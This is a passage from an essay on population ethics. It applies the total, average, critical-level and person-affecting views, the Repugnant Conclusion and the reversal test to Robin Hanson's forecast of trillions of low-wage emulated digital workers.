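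Someone in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed treating each person and all their copies as one "citizen unit", with a guaranteed income, one vote and responsibility for supporting its own members. A unit that multiplied recklessly would then impoverish only itself. Critics replied that efficient units might take resources from the others, and that most minds could still end up poor. For example, 100 units might each have enough income to run 1,000 minds at subsistence. If 99 of them kept ten minds each and one kept 1,000, just over half of all minds would live at subsistence, even though 99% of the units were rich.

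### How long the human-like stage lasts

Hanson's prediction of contented workers may be right for the early em era and Bostrom's fears right for what follows, so the verdict depends partly on how long each stage lasts. If a trillion workers ran at 1,000 times human speed, and their lives were worth 2 points per subjective year while they remained human-like, two calendar years of that stage would produce as much welfare as eight billion humans would in 125,000 years at 4 points per person per year. If engineers found the profitable edits after 50 subjective years, the good stage would last 18 days and produce as much welfare as those humans would in about 3,000 years.

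If the workers who came next were unconscious, the earlier total would stay the same. But if they also displaced humanity, and humans would otherwise have lasted much more than 3,000 years, the loss would be greater than the gain. Conscious workers at −0.1 points per subjective year would cancel the 50 good years after one calendar year, or in under nine hours if there were 1,000 times as many of them.

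If a tax on edited minds delayed the change until 500 subjective years had passed instead of 50, the good stage would last ten times as long. A cap on copying might make it longer still, and would leave each worker much better off while it lasted. The cap would also prevent 252,000 of the uncapped market's 256,000 lawyers from ever existing.

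## Adding up lives: how the verdict changes with the rule

We need a rule for comparing populations of different sizes to judge whether a cap on copying is worth the lives it prevents. Philosophers have proposed several, which lead to very different verdicts on a world of digital workers.

### Four rules and one case

Write n for the number of lives in a world and w for their average welfare, measured from the zero point. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, values a world as follows on three of the main views:

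total view: n × w

average view: w

critical-level view: n × (w − c)

Here c is the critical level, the welfare a life must exceed for adding it to make the world better. On the total view, c is zero.

Person-affecting views come in many forms. The simplest considers only the people who exist in both worlds, and adds up what they gain and lose:

change = sum of (welfare after − welfare before) for everyone who exists either way

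Now take 8 billion humans with a welfare of 5 each, and add a trillion digital workers with a welfare of 0.5 each. Suppose that nothing changes for the humans, that all the workers are conscious and that each counts as one life.

The humans have 40 billion points in total and the workers add 500 billion, so on the total view the world becomes much better. The average falls from 5 to about 0.54, because 1,008 billion lives now share 540 billion points. If the critical level is 1, each worker falls half a point short of it, so adding the workers counts as a loss of 500 billion. On the simple person-affecting view, the world is no better or worse, since no human's welfare changes. If the workers made the humans rich and raised each human's welfare to 6, this view would imply a gain of 8 billion, even if the workers were in agony.

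Hanson thinks trillions of extra lives worth living would be good, which fits the total view. Armstrong, who prefers better lives to more lives, could hold the average view or a critical-level view. They could agree on every number in this example and still give opposite verdicts.

### Replacing the humans

If the workers exist instead of the humans, the total is 500 billion rather than 40 billion. The humans' disappearance costs less than a tenth of what the workers add. To find how bad the workers' lives could be before the exchange lowered the total, let H humans have a welfare of h each and N workers a welfare of v each. The totals are equal when N × v = H × h, so the break-even welfare per worker is

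v = H × h ÷ N = 8 billion × 5 ÷ 1 trillion = 0.04

A worker's life would need to be only 0.8% as good as a human's. This figure depends on the number of workers, and the break-even level falls from 0.5 with 80 billion workers to 0.005 with 8 trillion.

On the average view, the workers' welfare would have to reach 5, however many workers there were. With a critical level of 1, it would have to reach 1.032, because each worker must reach the critical level and also make up a small share (0.032) of what the humans would have contributed.

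The person-affecting result depends on how the humans disappear. If the workers displace people who are alive today, those people lose their remaining welfare, which is at most 40 billion. If people instead stop having children, and workers take the place of humans who would otherwise have been born, nobody who exists in both outcomes loses anything.

### A miserable minority

So far all the workers have had the same welfare. Suppose instead that 5% of them live at −10 and the rest at 0.5. Their average is then

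0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.025

and adding a trillion of them lowers the total by 25 billion. The total view now implies that the world would be better without them, although 95% of them have lives worth living.

If the contented workers have a welfare of g and the miserable ones are b points below zero, the workers' total turns negative when the miserable share exceeds

g ÷ (g + b)

With g at 0.5 and b at 10, the limit is 4.8%. It rises to 16.7% if the contented workers are at 2 instead, and falls to 0.5% if the miserable ones are at −100. When most lives are only slightly good, the verdict can depend on whether 4% or 5% of the workers are miserable, and no forecast of their lives is nearly that precise. The errors might not average out, either. If 1,000 people each supplied an equal share of the workers, 50 people whose copies were miserable would be enough to make the total negative.

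Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the workers are conscious. This table gives the result if they are certainly conscious, with the expected result at a 50% chance in brackets. The average column gives the new average, compared with 5 before, and the other columns give changes in billions of points.

| Case | Total | Average | Critical level of 1 | Person-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
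| Workers added | +500 (+250) | 0.54 (2.77) | −500 (−250) | 0 (0) |
| Workers replace humans | +460 (+210) | 0.5 (undefined) | −532 (−282) | up to −40 (the same) |
| Workers added, 5% at −10 | −25 (−12.5) | 0.01 (2.51) | −1,025 (−512.5) | 0 (0) |
| Workers replace humans, 5% at −10 | −65 (−52.5) | −0.025 (undefined) | −1,057 (−544.5) | up to −40 (the same) |

If the workers are added to the human population, uncertainty about whether they are conscious makes each effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. If they replace humans, the break-even welfare on the total view doubles to 0.08, because the loss of the humans' 40 billion points is certain while the workers' contribution is not. The average view gives no expected result for replacement, because a world of unconscious machines has no lives to average. On the person-affecting view, humans lose as much if the machines that replace them are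 unconscious as they would if the machines were conscious.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The result that a trillion slightly good lives can be better than 8 billion much better ones is close to what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit (1986) states it in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* as the claim that for any ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger number of people whose existence would be better, even though their lives would be barely worth living. As an example of such lives, he imagined people who never suffer but have nothing except "muzak and potatoes". He compared these lives to bottles that each hold a single drop of milk, since a vast heap of them could hold more milk than a smaller number of full bottles.

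Philosophers usually treat the repugnant conclusion as a thought experiment, since nobody could feed that many people. Cheap copying would remove much of that obstacle, and competition might keep living standards low. But pay near subsistence doesn't have to mean welfare near zero. *Turning the repugnant conclusion into utopia* (2009), a blog post responding to Hanson, suggests that a software mind could be designed to be very happy with barely enough resources to run. If all trillion workers had a welfare of 5, replacing the humans would leave the average unchanged and multiply the total by 125.

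Parfit also doubted that maximising total welfare would in practice lead to a world of barely good lives, because each person uses resources just to reach zero welfare. Suppose there are 3,600 units of resources to share, and a life that gets r units has a welfare of √r − 1, so one unit brings it to zero.

| Units per life | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |
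| 4 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| 9 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| 16 | 225 | 3 | 675 |

On the total view, 900 lives would be best. Employers would have no reason to stop there, since they gain from further copies until wages fall to running cost. If life at that wage were close to neutral, someone who cared only about total welfare should want to limit copying too. Even on the total view, which favours Hanson's forecast most, the future he describes does well only if lives at subsistence are good, not just numerous.

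### The argument from adding people

People who find the conclusion repugnant can't simply reject the total view, because Parfit showed that more modest beliefs lead to the same place. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a short numerical version of the argument, which works equally well with digital workers:

| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 billion humans at 5 | 40 billion |
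| B | The same humans at 5.1, and a trillion workers at 0.4 | 440.8 billion |
| C | The same humans and workers, all at 0.5 | 504 billion |

B seems better than A, because the humans are better off and the workers have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same people, more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C must be better than A, even though the lives in C are only slightly good.

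B is roughly Hanson's forecast. Anyone who denies that B is better than A has to believe that adding people with worthwhile lives can make the world worse even when everyone else gains. Parfit's own version relies only on the weaker claim that the extra people do not make things worse. He imagined two groups, one on each side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, with one group worse off through nobody's fault. He found it hard to believe that the worse-off group should never have existed.

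However, the inequality in Hanson's world might be somebody's fault. Humans would own much of the hardware that the workers pay to run on, and might have written the laws that keep the workers poor. Parfit's comparison excludes injustice, so a critic can accept it and still think that B is worse than A. Such injustice would be a good reason to want better terms for the workers, but a weaker reason to wish they had never lived, if they are glad to be alive.

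Denying that C is better than B is also difficult. Parfit says it would require the elitist view that the condition of the best-off people matters most. These numbers allow another objection, since each human loses 4.6 points so that each worker can gain 0.1, and some people don't think tiny benefits can add up to outweigh a large loss. But the argument can take smaller steps. Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”* uses an example that doubles the population with little change in anybody's welfare. If each doubling reduced the existing people's welfare by 28%, seven doublings would turn 8 billion people at 5 into about a trillion at 0.5.

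A few philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Huemer replies that someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each trade and end up back where they started with less money.

### Whether to trust the repugnance

Huemer thinks we should accept the conclusion and distrust our reaction to it. When people compare the two worlds, they may be picking the one they would rather live in, which ignores the people who would exist only in the larger one. People are also bad at grasping large numbers, so a trillion lives may not feel very different from a billion.

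Parfit disagreed in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). He argued that we can understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better, even if we can't picture the numbers. For example, someone makes no mistake in arithmetic by thinking that no amount of muzak would make up for the loss of Mozart.

The reaction also depends on what the lives are like. Parfit describes three versions of the larger world. In the first, people live for only a day or an hour, but happily. In the second, they have wonderful experiences and terrible ones that almost cancel out. In the third, nothing bad happens to them and very little good happens either. He found the first version significantly less repugnant, because some of the best things in life would still exist. Hanson's two-hour copies could belong to the first version if they enjoyed their work, and to the third if they just didn't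 mind it.

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) that the conclusion counts as evidence against total views only if every instance of it seems repugnant. A world of a trillion craftsmen absorbed in their work might be an instance that doesn't seem repugnant. Someone repelled by Hanson's world might be reacting to the deletion, the long hours or the unequal ownership, none of which is part of the conclusion.

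### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but can favour creating people who suffer. If we start again with 8 billion humans at 5, adding a trillion workers at 0.5 lowers the average to 0.54. Adding a billion people at −10 lowers it only to 3.33, so on the average view, creating a billion tormented people is better than creating a trillion mildly contented ones. This holds for up to about 3.4 billion tormented people. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

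The average also depends on whose lives are counted. Arrhenius notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that a population might include everyone who ever lives or only those who live during some shorter period. Parfit rejected averaging over the people alive at a given time, because the world would then improve if everyone except the happiest died. But if past people count, the verdict on digital workers depends on how well those people lived. Suppose 100 billion people lived before us with an average welfare of 0.1. Adding the workers would then raise the average from 0.46 to 0.50. If our ancestors averaged 1, adding the workers would lower it from 1.30 to 0.58. Parfit objected that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children, and it seems no more relevant to whether a lawyer should copy herself.

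Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. Greaves gives the formula w × g(n), where w is average wellbeing and g rises with population n but levels off towards a ceiling. If g is n ÷ (n + K), then K sets how soon extra people stop adding much. With K at 10 billion, adding the workers lowers the value of the world from 2.2 to 0.53. With K at a trillion, it raises the value from 0.04 to 0.27. So even someone who accepts a variable-value view has to choose K before they can tell what it implies here. Parfit objected in 2016 that another life of suffering is no less bad because many others are already suffering. A formula that levels off for good lives would need some justification for treating bad ones differently.

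Critical-level views also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 1, a trillion workers at 0.5 count as −500 billion, while 40 billion people at −10 count as only −440 billion, so the view implies that it would be better to create the 40 billion. Parfit thinks the name "sadistic" is unfair, because anyone who holds the view would regret the existence of both groups, but he can't see how the view could be true.

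Lowering the critical level eases this problem but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. At a critical level of 0.4, for example, the trillion workers count as plus 100 billion. Another version treats lives between zero and the critical level as neither good nor bad for the world. It then wouldn't matter whether an employer created workers at 0.9 or at 0.1, an implication Parfit calls the Callous Conclusion.

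The simple person-affecting view avoids these results by ignoring people whose existence depends on the choice. That leads to the non-identity problem, which Karnofsky explains with climate change. A policy that cuts emissions also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so in time the people alive will be different from those who would have lived under another policy. Nobody born later can then say that higher emissions made them worse off, because otherwise they would not have existed.

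Laws about digital workers would have the same effect. Suppose one law leads to a trillion workers at 0.5 and another leads to a different trillion at 3. Unless copies of the same original count as the same person, no worker exists under both laws, so on the simple view neither law is better. The same would be true if one law led to bliss and the other to torture.

Some people try to repair the view by counting miserable lives as bad and good ones as neutral. The miserable 5% would then count as minus 500 billion, even if the other 95% lived in bliss. Karnofsky points out that under this rule every new life is a risk with no possible benefit, so we should hope for human extinction.

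Others compare each person's life with the best that person could have had. A worker at 0.5 who could have had 3 would count as harmed by 2.5. This gives her employer a reason to treat her better, but it implies that a world without her would be better than one where she has a life she likes.

Parfit preferred a different solution, suggesting that enough lives of very high quality might be better than any number of much less good lives, even though each of the lesser lives adds some value. The usual objection is that a long series of small steps connects the best lives to the drab ones, and such a large difference seems to have no point at which it could begin. Parfit answered that very different lives are only roughly comparable, so there need not be a sharp boundary. On his view, how we judge Hanson's world would depend on whether the workers' lives lack the best things altogether or only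 contain less of them. For example, a lawyer who loves her work but has no time for music might still have one of the best things in life.

### Why no rule satisfies everyone

Philosophers spent years looking for Theory X, Parfit's name for a rule without any such consequences. Arrhenius and others have proved that, for certain short lists of conditions, no rule can meet every condition on the list, although each looks reasonable by itself.

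The argument from A to C is a simple example of such a proof. No rule can consistently include all four of these claims: B is better than A, C is better than B, "better than" is transitive, and C is not better than A. The stronger theorems don't assume that adding people with good lives can't make things worse. Some assume only that adding people who suffer is never better than adding people with lives worth living, along with conditions such as not favouring inequality for its own sake.

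*One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009) observes that the earlier theorems all include a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves therefore notes that someone who accepts it and closely related conclusions avoids all the existing theorems. This is a serious point in favour of the total view, though it would not persuade anyone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe than the other conditions.

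In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement called *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that the theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive in judging it. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagreed about why a theory need not avoid the conclusion. Some think our intuitions about it are unreliable. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the question to make sense.

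Some of the signatories also argue that the conclusion may never matter in practice, since the enormous population it describes may be impossible. This argument is weaker for minds that can be copied. Parfit also argued in 1986 that practical impossibility is no defence, because we can test a principle by imagining cases that will never arise.

The rules may still agree about some real decisions. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* raises this possibility for climate policy. Whether the rules agree about a cap on copying depends on the numbers. Suppose 4,000 lawyers would each have a welfare of 6 under a cap, and 256,000 would each have 0.5 without one.

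| Rule | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 24,000 | 128,000 |
| Average | 6 | 0.5 |
| Critical level of 1 | 20,000 | −128,000 |
| Person-affecting | no loss | the 4,000 lose 22,000 |

Only the total view favours leaving copying free. If the uncapped lawyers each had a welfare of 0.09 or less, the total view would also favour the cap, because their total welfare would fall below 24,000. People who hold any of the four views could then vote for the cap.

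### Priority and equality

Many people think that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. One way to express this is to replace each life's welfare, w, with a priority-weighted value that rises more slowly at higher levels, such as

1 − e^(−w/5)

where e is about 2.72. A life at 5 then counts as 0.63, one at 0.5 as 0.095 and one at −10 as −6.39. Adding these values gives a total view with priority for the worst off.

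Giving priority to the worst off has two opposite effects on the verdict. If all the workers have lives worth living, it makes replacing the humans look even better, because the first points of welfare count for more than later ones. The break-even welfare falls from 0.04 to about 0.025. But misery also counts for more, so the share of workers at −10 that would make the workers' total negative falls from 4.8% to 1.5%. Priority therefore counts against a vast population of poor workers only if enough of them are miserable.

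Equality, by contrast, concerns the gaps between people. Adding the workers creates a gap of 4.5 points between them and the humans, while replacing the humans with them leaves everyone equal at 0.5. Replacement would be better if only equality mattered, even though the workers would be no better off and the humans would be gone. Equality therefore makes sense only as one consideration among others.

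Redistribution might not do much for the workers either. If each human gave up one point of welfare and the workers gained the same total, each worker would gain only 0.008 points. Transfers would help much more if the money that buys a human one point could buy the workers hundreds of points in total, which is possible if a little extra running time makes a large difference to them.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

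On all the rules so far, enough happiness can make up for some suffering. Karnofsky considers the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a consequence of the total view that many people find even harder to accept than Parfit's. It says that a world full of flourishing people could be worse than one with just as many people suffering horribly, provided the second world also contained enough people with mediocre lives. In a smaller version with digital workers, 50 billion are at −10 and 1.1 trillion are at 0.5. Their total is 50 billion, compared with 40 billion for 8 billion humans at 5.

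Some people reject any such trade. An essay at the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that adding beings never makes the world better in itself, that nothing positive can counterbalance misery, and that the best population size is zero. On this view, creating a trillion contented workers and one miserable one would make the world worse.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen shows that less extreme beliefs can lead somewhere similar. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, starts from two claims:

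- Some number of people living in terrible agony, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of people whose lives fall just short of being worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough lives just short of worth living along with them makes it worse overall.

Suppose one agonised life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. Then ten billion agonised lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. So a single agonised life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second claim, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any amount of good, so a single agonised life must also outweigh any amount of good.

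The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "better than" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. Mogensen finds each step plausible but doesn't insist on the result. The result seems to imply that extinction would be desirable, since any long future will probably contain someone in agony. A defender could answer that the agony required may be so extreme that nobody ever experiences it, or that we can have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcome is best. A critic could reject the second claim and say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones.

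If Mogensen's result is right, a very large workforce is dangerous even when each worker is almost perfectly safe. If each of a trillion workers has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending up in such agony, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. But our world would fail the same test if it contains any such lives, so the comparison may depend on how many each world has. If one human in 1,000 lived in that condition, there would be 8 million such lives. At a hundredth of that rate, a trillion workers would include 10 million.

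### Living every life in turn

The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested in 1946 comparing populations by imagining that we had to live all the lives in them, one after another. Roger Crisp discusses this test in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would the End of the World really be so Bad?* To avoid puzzles about becoming other people, he imagines a machine that keeps you alive and plays every sentient being's experiences into your mind. He isn't sure that all this would be better than no experience, because perhaps no amount of good could make up for so much agony.

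If you lived every life in the world of humans and workers, one after another, you would live 8 billion lives at 5 and a trillion at 0.5. If every point counted equally, the sequence would be worth 540 billion, the same as on the total view. If you instead lived only one of those lives, chosen at random, your expected welfare would be 0.54, the same as on the average view. Both tests treat everyone impartially, but only the first has you live the extra lives in addition to the human ones.

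The test makes it harder to ignore a miserable minority. If 5% of the workers were at −10, you would have to live through 50 billion terrible lives, and you might refuse even if the other lives brought the total well above zero. Crisp suggests thinking about this the next time you are in severe pain, since most people are comfortable when they judge such trades.

One commenter on the essay objected that imagining someone else's life is a poor guide to how it feels to them. Crisp accepted the warning but doubted that we are wrong about severe pain. Another commenter thought that most lives are good on balance, and that future minds might have joys far beyond ours. Crisp replied that those joys might not be worth the suffering that came first.

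The test may not favour a long series of slightly good lives either. Parfit asked people to choose between a hundred wonderful years and an eternity of muzak and potatoes, and someone could reasonably choose the hundred years even though the eternity contains more total pleasure. Also, in the test, one person lives through all the suffering and all the happiness, and can look forward to better lives after the bad ones. The 50 billion miserable workers would have no better lives to look forward to, because the good lives would belong to others.

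## Whether to judge by our values or by theirs

Every rule for adding up lives needs a rating of how good each life is, and so far people alive today have supplied those ratings. Digital workers might rate lives differently. For example, they might think that work gives life its purpose and that we waste most of our wealth. If their ratings conflict with ours, our judgment of their world depends on whose ratings we use.

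### Descendants we might disown

People have faced this kind of conflict before. Hanson's *How Culturally Plastic?* lists what foragers would have disliked about farming, including marriage, property, war, inequality and the loss of much of their art, leisure and travel. A farmer of a thousand years ago would have been just as shocked by a world in which people vote for their leaders, have little religion, spend 15 years at school and take detailed orders in factories.

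Hanson builds an argument on this history, in a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints:

1. Foragers often strongly criticised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers criticised industrial society. Many must have felt like disowning any descendants who took up the new ways.
2. If they had asked us, we would have advised them to study those descendants' lives and opinions in some detail first.
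3. The people of the next era may differ from us as much as we differ from farmers.
4. So we should take our own advice, find out what digital workers enjoy and are proud of, and listen to their criticisms of us.

He compares us to parents thinking of disowning a son for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. The parents should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or only an opinion they picked up in support of a deeper value.

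The same question can change a verdict on digital workers. Suppose a reader rates a lawyer's life at −1 after taking off three points for her long hours, two because long hours exhaust people and one because free time matters in itself. If the lawyer starts every shift rested, the first reason doesn't apply to her, and the reader should raise the score to +1. A reader who took off all three points because free time matters in itself would have no reason to change the score.

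Hanson accepts that some people will study the em era closely and still reject it. He says they may be right that rejecting it keeps them true to their core values, and that he can't confidently call them wrong. His argument is therefore a good reason to study the em era before judging it, but not a reason to expect that we will approve of it.

The history is not very reassuring either. A forager who predicted that farming would bring longer hours, war and inequality would have been right. And if Clark is right, the average person in 1800, some ten thousand years later, still lived no better than their remote ancestors. We may still think the forager should have welcomed farming, because it led to modern medicine or because it allowed far more people to live. But neither reason depends on the farmers' good opinion of themselves.

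Each era's preference for its own ways also proves little, because people generally grow up attached to the customs around them, whether values are improving or getting worse. Digital workers' approval of their lives would be even weaker evidence, since employers would copy people who already liked that kind of life.

The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because a disowned son already exists and goes on living. Digital workers don't exist yet, and rejecting their era would mean trying to ensure that they never do. That makes the decision more serious for anyone who thinks extra good lives improve the world. It makes the decision easier for others, since a couple who choose not to have children treat no one as badly as parents who throw out a son.

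It is also uncertain what the digital workers' values would be. Hanson expects poverty to push them towards the values of farmers, such as religion, conformity and hard work, partly because poor people today tend to be more conservative. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. If he is right, we can infer little about the workers' values from their poverty.

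### Approving of whatever comes

In *Book Review*, Alexander is infuriated by people who argue that our ancestors would have hated racial equality, secularism and open sexuality, and would have been wrong, so we should approve in advance of whatever values the future holds.

Alexander once read a science fiction story about a spacefaring future that was ordinary except that rape was legal and people thought of opposition to it as we think of bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining this. Alexander concludes that people who say they accept all future values have usually pictured only values slightly more progressive than their own. But the question of whether to worry about changing values arises only when the new values really violate ours, so someone who has ruled out such cases hasn't answered it.

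This refutes blanket approval, which Hanson doesn't defend. Alexander calls the passage a digression and credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset even people who claim to be relaxed about such things. He is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset.

He next challenges Hanson directly by comparing the em world to that of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Both have little crime, plenty of food and full employment. In Huxley's world, the state breeds people for their jobs, conditions them to enjoy their work and keeps them content with a drug. Most readers find that world horrible, so they must care about something besides comfort and contentment. But the example doesn't show that Hanson's world lacks whatever Huxley's lacks. Hanson's typical workers begin as ambitious adults who volunteer, and they can fall in love and grieve. They would come to resemble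 Huxley's characters if employers edited them in the ways Alexander fears.

Finally, Alexander asks whether we can defend our values even if we admit that they are accidents of our time and place. He grants that our ancestors would look at us with horror, and that a world of people who are happy working 18 hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. But he wants to be able to say "they're my provincial arbitrary values" and make any sacrifice to defend them.

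People can do this, just as parents can keep loving their children after learning that they would have loved different ones. But a defender of slavery could have said the same about his values, and digital workers could say it about theirs. So the argument gives people who don't already share Alexander's values no reason to side with him. Others might also bear the sacrifice, since preventing the em era would keep trillions of possible workers from ever living, including any who would have been glad to live.

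Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander has an especially strong version of the forager's preference for leisure over work. Most of the people we respect and celebrate today are workaholics, he wrote, so he doesn't believe that most of us would see no value in digital workers like them. Here he is arguing that the workers would do well by our own standards, which is a different defence from the one about descendants. This argument depends on why we admire hard workers. We may admire a surgeon mainly for the patients she saves, and we can admire a few people like her without wanting everyone to live as she does. Hanson also concedes that the change would bring losses as well as gains, and that people can sensibly worry about the losses.

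### The dreamtime

Hanson also doubts our judgement because we live at a very unusual time. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, he argues that our wealth is a brief exception between two long periods of life near subsistence. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Growth must therefore slow, and groups that have many children will eventually outgrow the economy unless some strong central power stops them. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live much as foragers did, in many separate cultures that change slowly. He thinks they will be poor but basically happy.

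Hanson says those descendants will remember our era as the one in which people were most able to believe crazy things and act on them. A forager with badly mistaken beliefs might starve, but wealth protects us from most of our mistakes. We also spend more on impressing one another in good times, and professional storytellers and advertisers are much better at persuading us than foragers were at persuading one another. His examples of the results include having far fewer children than we could afford and buying medicine that doesn't make us healthier. He imagines our descendants writing tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the slow, stable ages ahead, were horrified and failed to prevent them.

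A commenter on the essay doubted the premise that everyone will be free to have as many children as they like. Those in charge have an interest in restricting reproduction wherever it causes them problems, so parts of the universe might stay rich while others fall back to subsistence. Leisure might then be rare in the long run but not disappear.

In 2024, Hanson wrote that the subject of delusions had distracted him. He had noticed that the modern world has far less cultural variety than the past and puts far less pressure on cultures to work well. But he had overlooked how fast culture was changing from within, and had thought little about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. He now sees the main problem as cultural drift, in which values keep changing with little to correct them. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he argues that weak selection has let people slide back towards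 foragers' habits and attitudes, which come more naturally to them than farmers' do. In an interview summarised in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he calls a single world culture a historical anomaly. In the podcast episode *Robin Hanson*, Faggella reports his warning that our world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor unless we change course radically.

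The revision matters if we judge by our values, because someone who opposes the em era to preserve today's attitudes to work and leisure can't assume those attitudes would otherwise last. If Hanson is right about drift, people in 2226 might find our attitudes strange even if nobody emulates a brain. The em era would then be worse by our values only if it departed from them further, or in a worse direction, than the alternative.

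### Whether rare or unfit values are worse

Even if Hanson is right about all of this, leisure may still be worth as much as we think. A two-week holiday takes up less than 4% of the year, and people don't enjoy it less for that reason. If only one human generation in a thousand ever had much free time, its members' lives would still be as good as they seemed, and the other 999 generations would have missed something valuable.

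The claim about delusions is a more serious challenge, because our moral beliefs might be among the delusions that wealth protects. But poverty corrects only certain kinds of mistake. A forager who was wrong about where to find water soon found out, whereas a farmer who wrongly believed slavery was acceptable could go on believing it, and may have been richer as a result. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, point out that a capacity for plunder, cheating and cruelty may well have helped our ancestors to reproduce, though it was disastrous for human welfare. So people's moral beliefs may become either more or less accurate when competition weakens.

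Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than we are, but nobody would call that outcome good. He thinks that few people would openly argue that fitter beings deserve the world's resources, but that many may half believe it, perhaps because they respect the natural order or feel that might makes right.

Fitness does matter, because a way of life that soon collapses can't do much good. One worth 10 points a year that lasts 200 years produces 2,000 points, while one worth 1 point a year that lasts 10,000 years produces 10,000. But if the second were worth −1 point a year, lasting longer would make its total worse.

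### The reversal test

People who reject the em world may also be biased in favour of what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with very reliable service, 60% preferred to keep what they had, and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. In the other group, 58% preferred to keep their own service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

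Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. If you think it would be bad either to increase something or to reduce it, you are claiming that the present amount is better than any amount close to it. Very few of the possible amounts can be the best one, so you need to explain why we already have it. Their example is human intelligence, which many people object to raising but hardly anyone wants to lower.

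Someone who objects to a world with more people and less leisure can take the same test by asking whether they would like a world with fewer people than today and more leisure. Armstrong, who prefers better lives to more lives, could say yes and pass. He might then have to accept that a world of four billion people with enough extra leisure would be better than ours.

Others will want to keep things as they are. To see what this commits them to, suppose people now have five hours of leisure a day, and each extra hour means a billion fewer people. With h hours of leisure there are then 13 − h billion people. If a life is worth c + h points, where c is the value of everything in it apart from leisure, the total in billions of points is

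(13 − h) × (c + h)

which is highest when h = (13 − c) ÷ 2. Today's five hours are best only if c is exactly 3. If c is 1, seven billion people with six hours each would be better, and if c is 5, nine billion people with four hours each would be better. Someone who insists on exactly five hours has to explain why c should be 3.

The same formula shows why the test is much weaker against people who reject the em world. If c is 5, today's world scores 80 and the best one, with four hours of leisure, scores 81. A world of 12 billion people with one hour each scores only 72, and one of three billion people with ten hours each scores 45. A judge can therefore reject both large changes while admitting that today's balance isn't perfect. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, and moving from eight billion humans to trillions of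 digital workers would be one. It would also change many things besides leisure, including bodies, childhood and death, so a critic may be objecting to one of those.

Bostrom and Ord also discuss good reasons for keeping things as they are: the losses from a change can outweigh the gains, or the change can be too risky. The risk that humans would lose everything is a good reason to be wary of the em era, but it isn't an objection to the workers' way of life.

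Because such reasons can hide a bias, Bostrom and Ord add a second test. In their example, a chemical in the water is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would cancel the effect. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence starts to rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would poison the water to stop this, so most people seem to think that higher intelligence is better.

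A similar argument applies to digital workers. Suppose falling birth rates are about to halve the human population, and we keep the number of minds at eight billion by creating four billion digital workers with little leisure. Later, births recover and the human population returns to eight billion. If we wouldn't want to phase the workers out, we apparently prefer 12 billion minds, a third of them with little leisure, to the original eight billion humans. That would be some reason to create the workers even if birth rates had never fallen. But we might keep them only because they had become our colleagues and friends, which is no reason to create them.

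This attachment to what already exists may be reasonable. G. A. Cohen held that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something better, and Jacob Nebel draws on this view to defend some cases of status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). In the Bible, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children were better in every way, Job would have good reason to wish he had kept the first ones. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) disputes part of Cohen's case, arguing that our reactions to his examples don't favor his view over more standard theories of value.

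If Cohen is right, we have a reason not to let digital workers replace humanity, even if their lives would be better than ours. That reason is much weaker against adding them to a world where humans carry on as before. Once digital workers had built a civilisation of their own, they would have the same kind of reason to preserve it, even if ours had been better.

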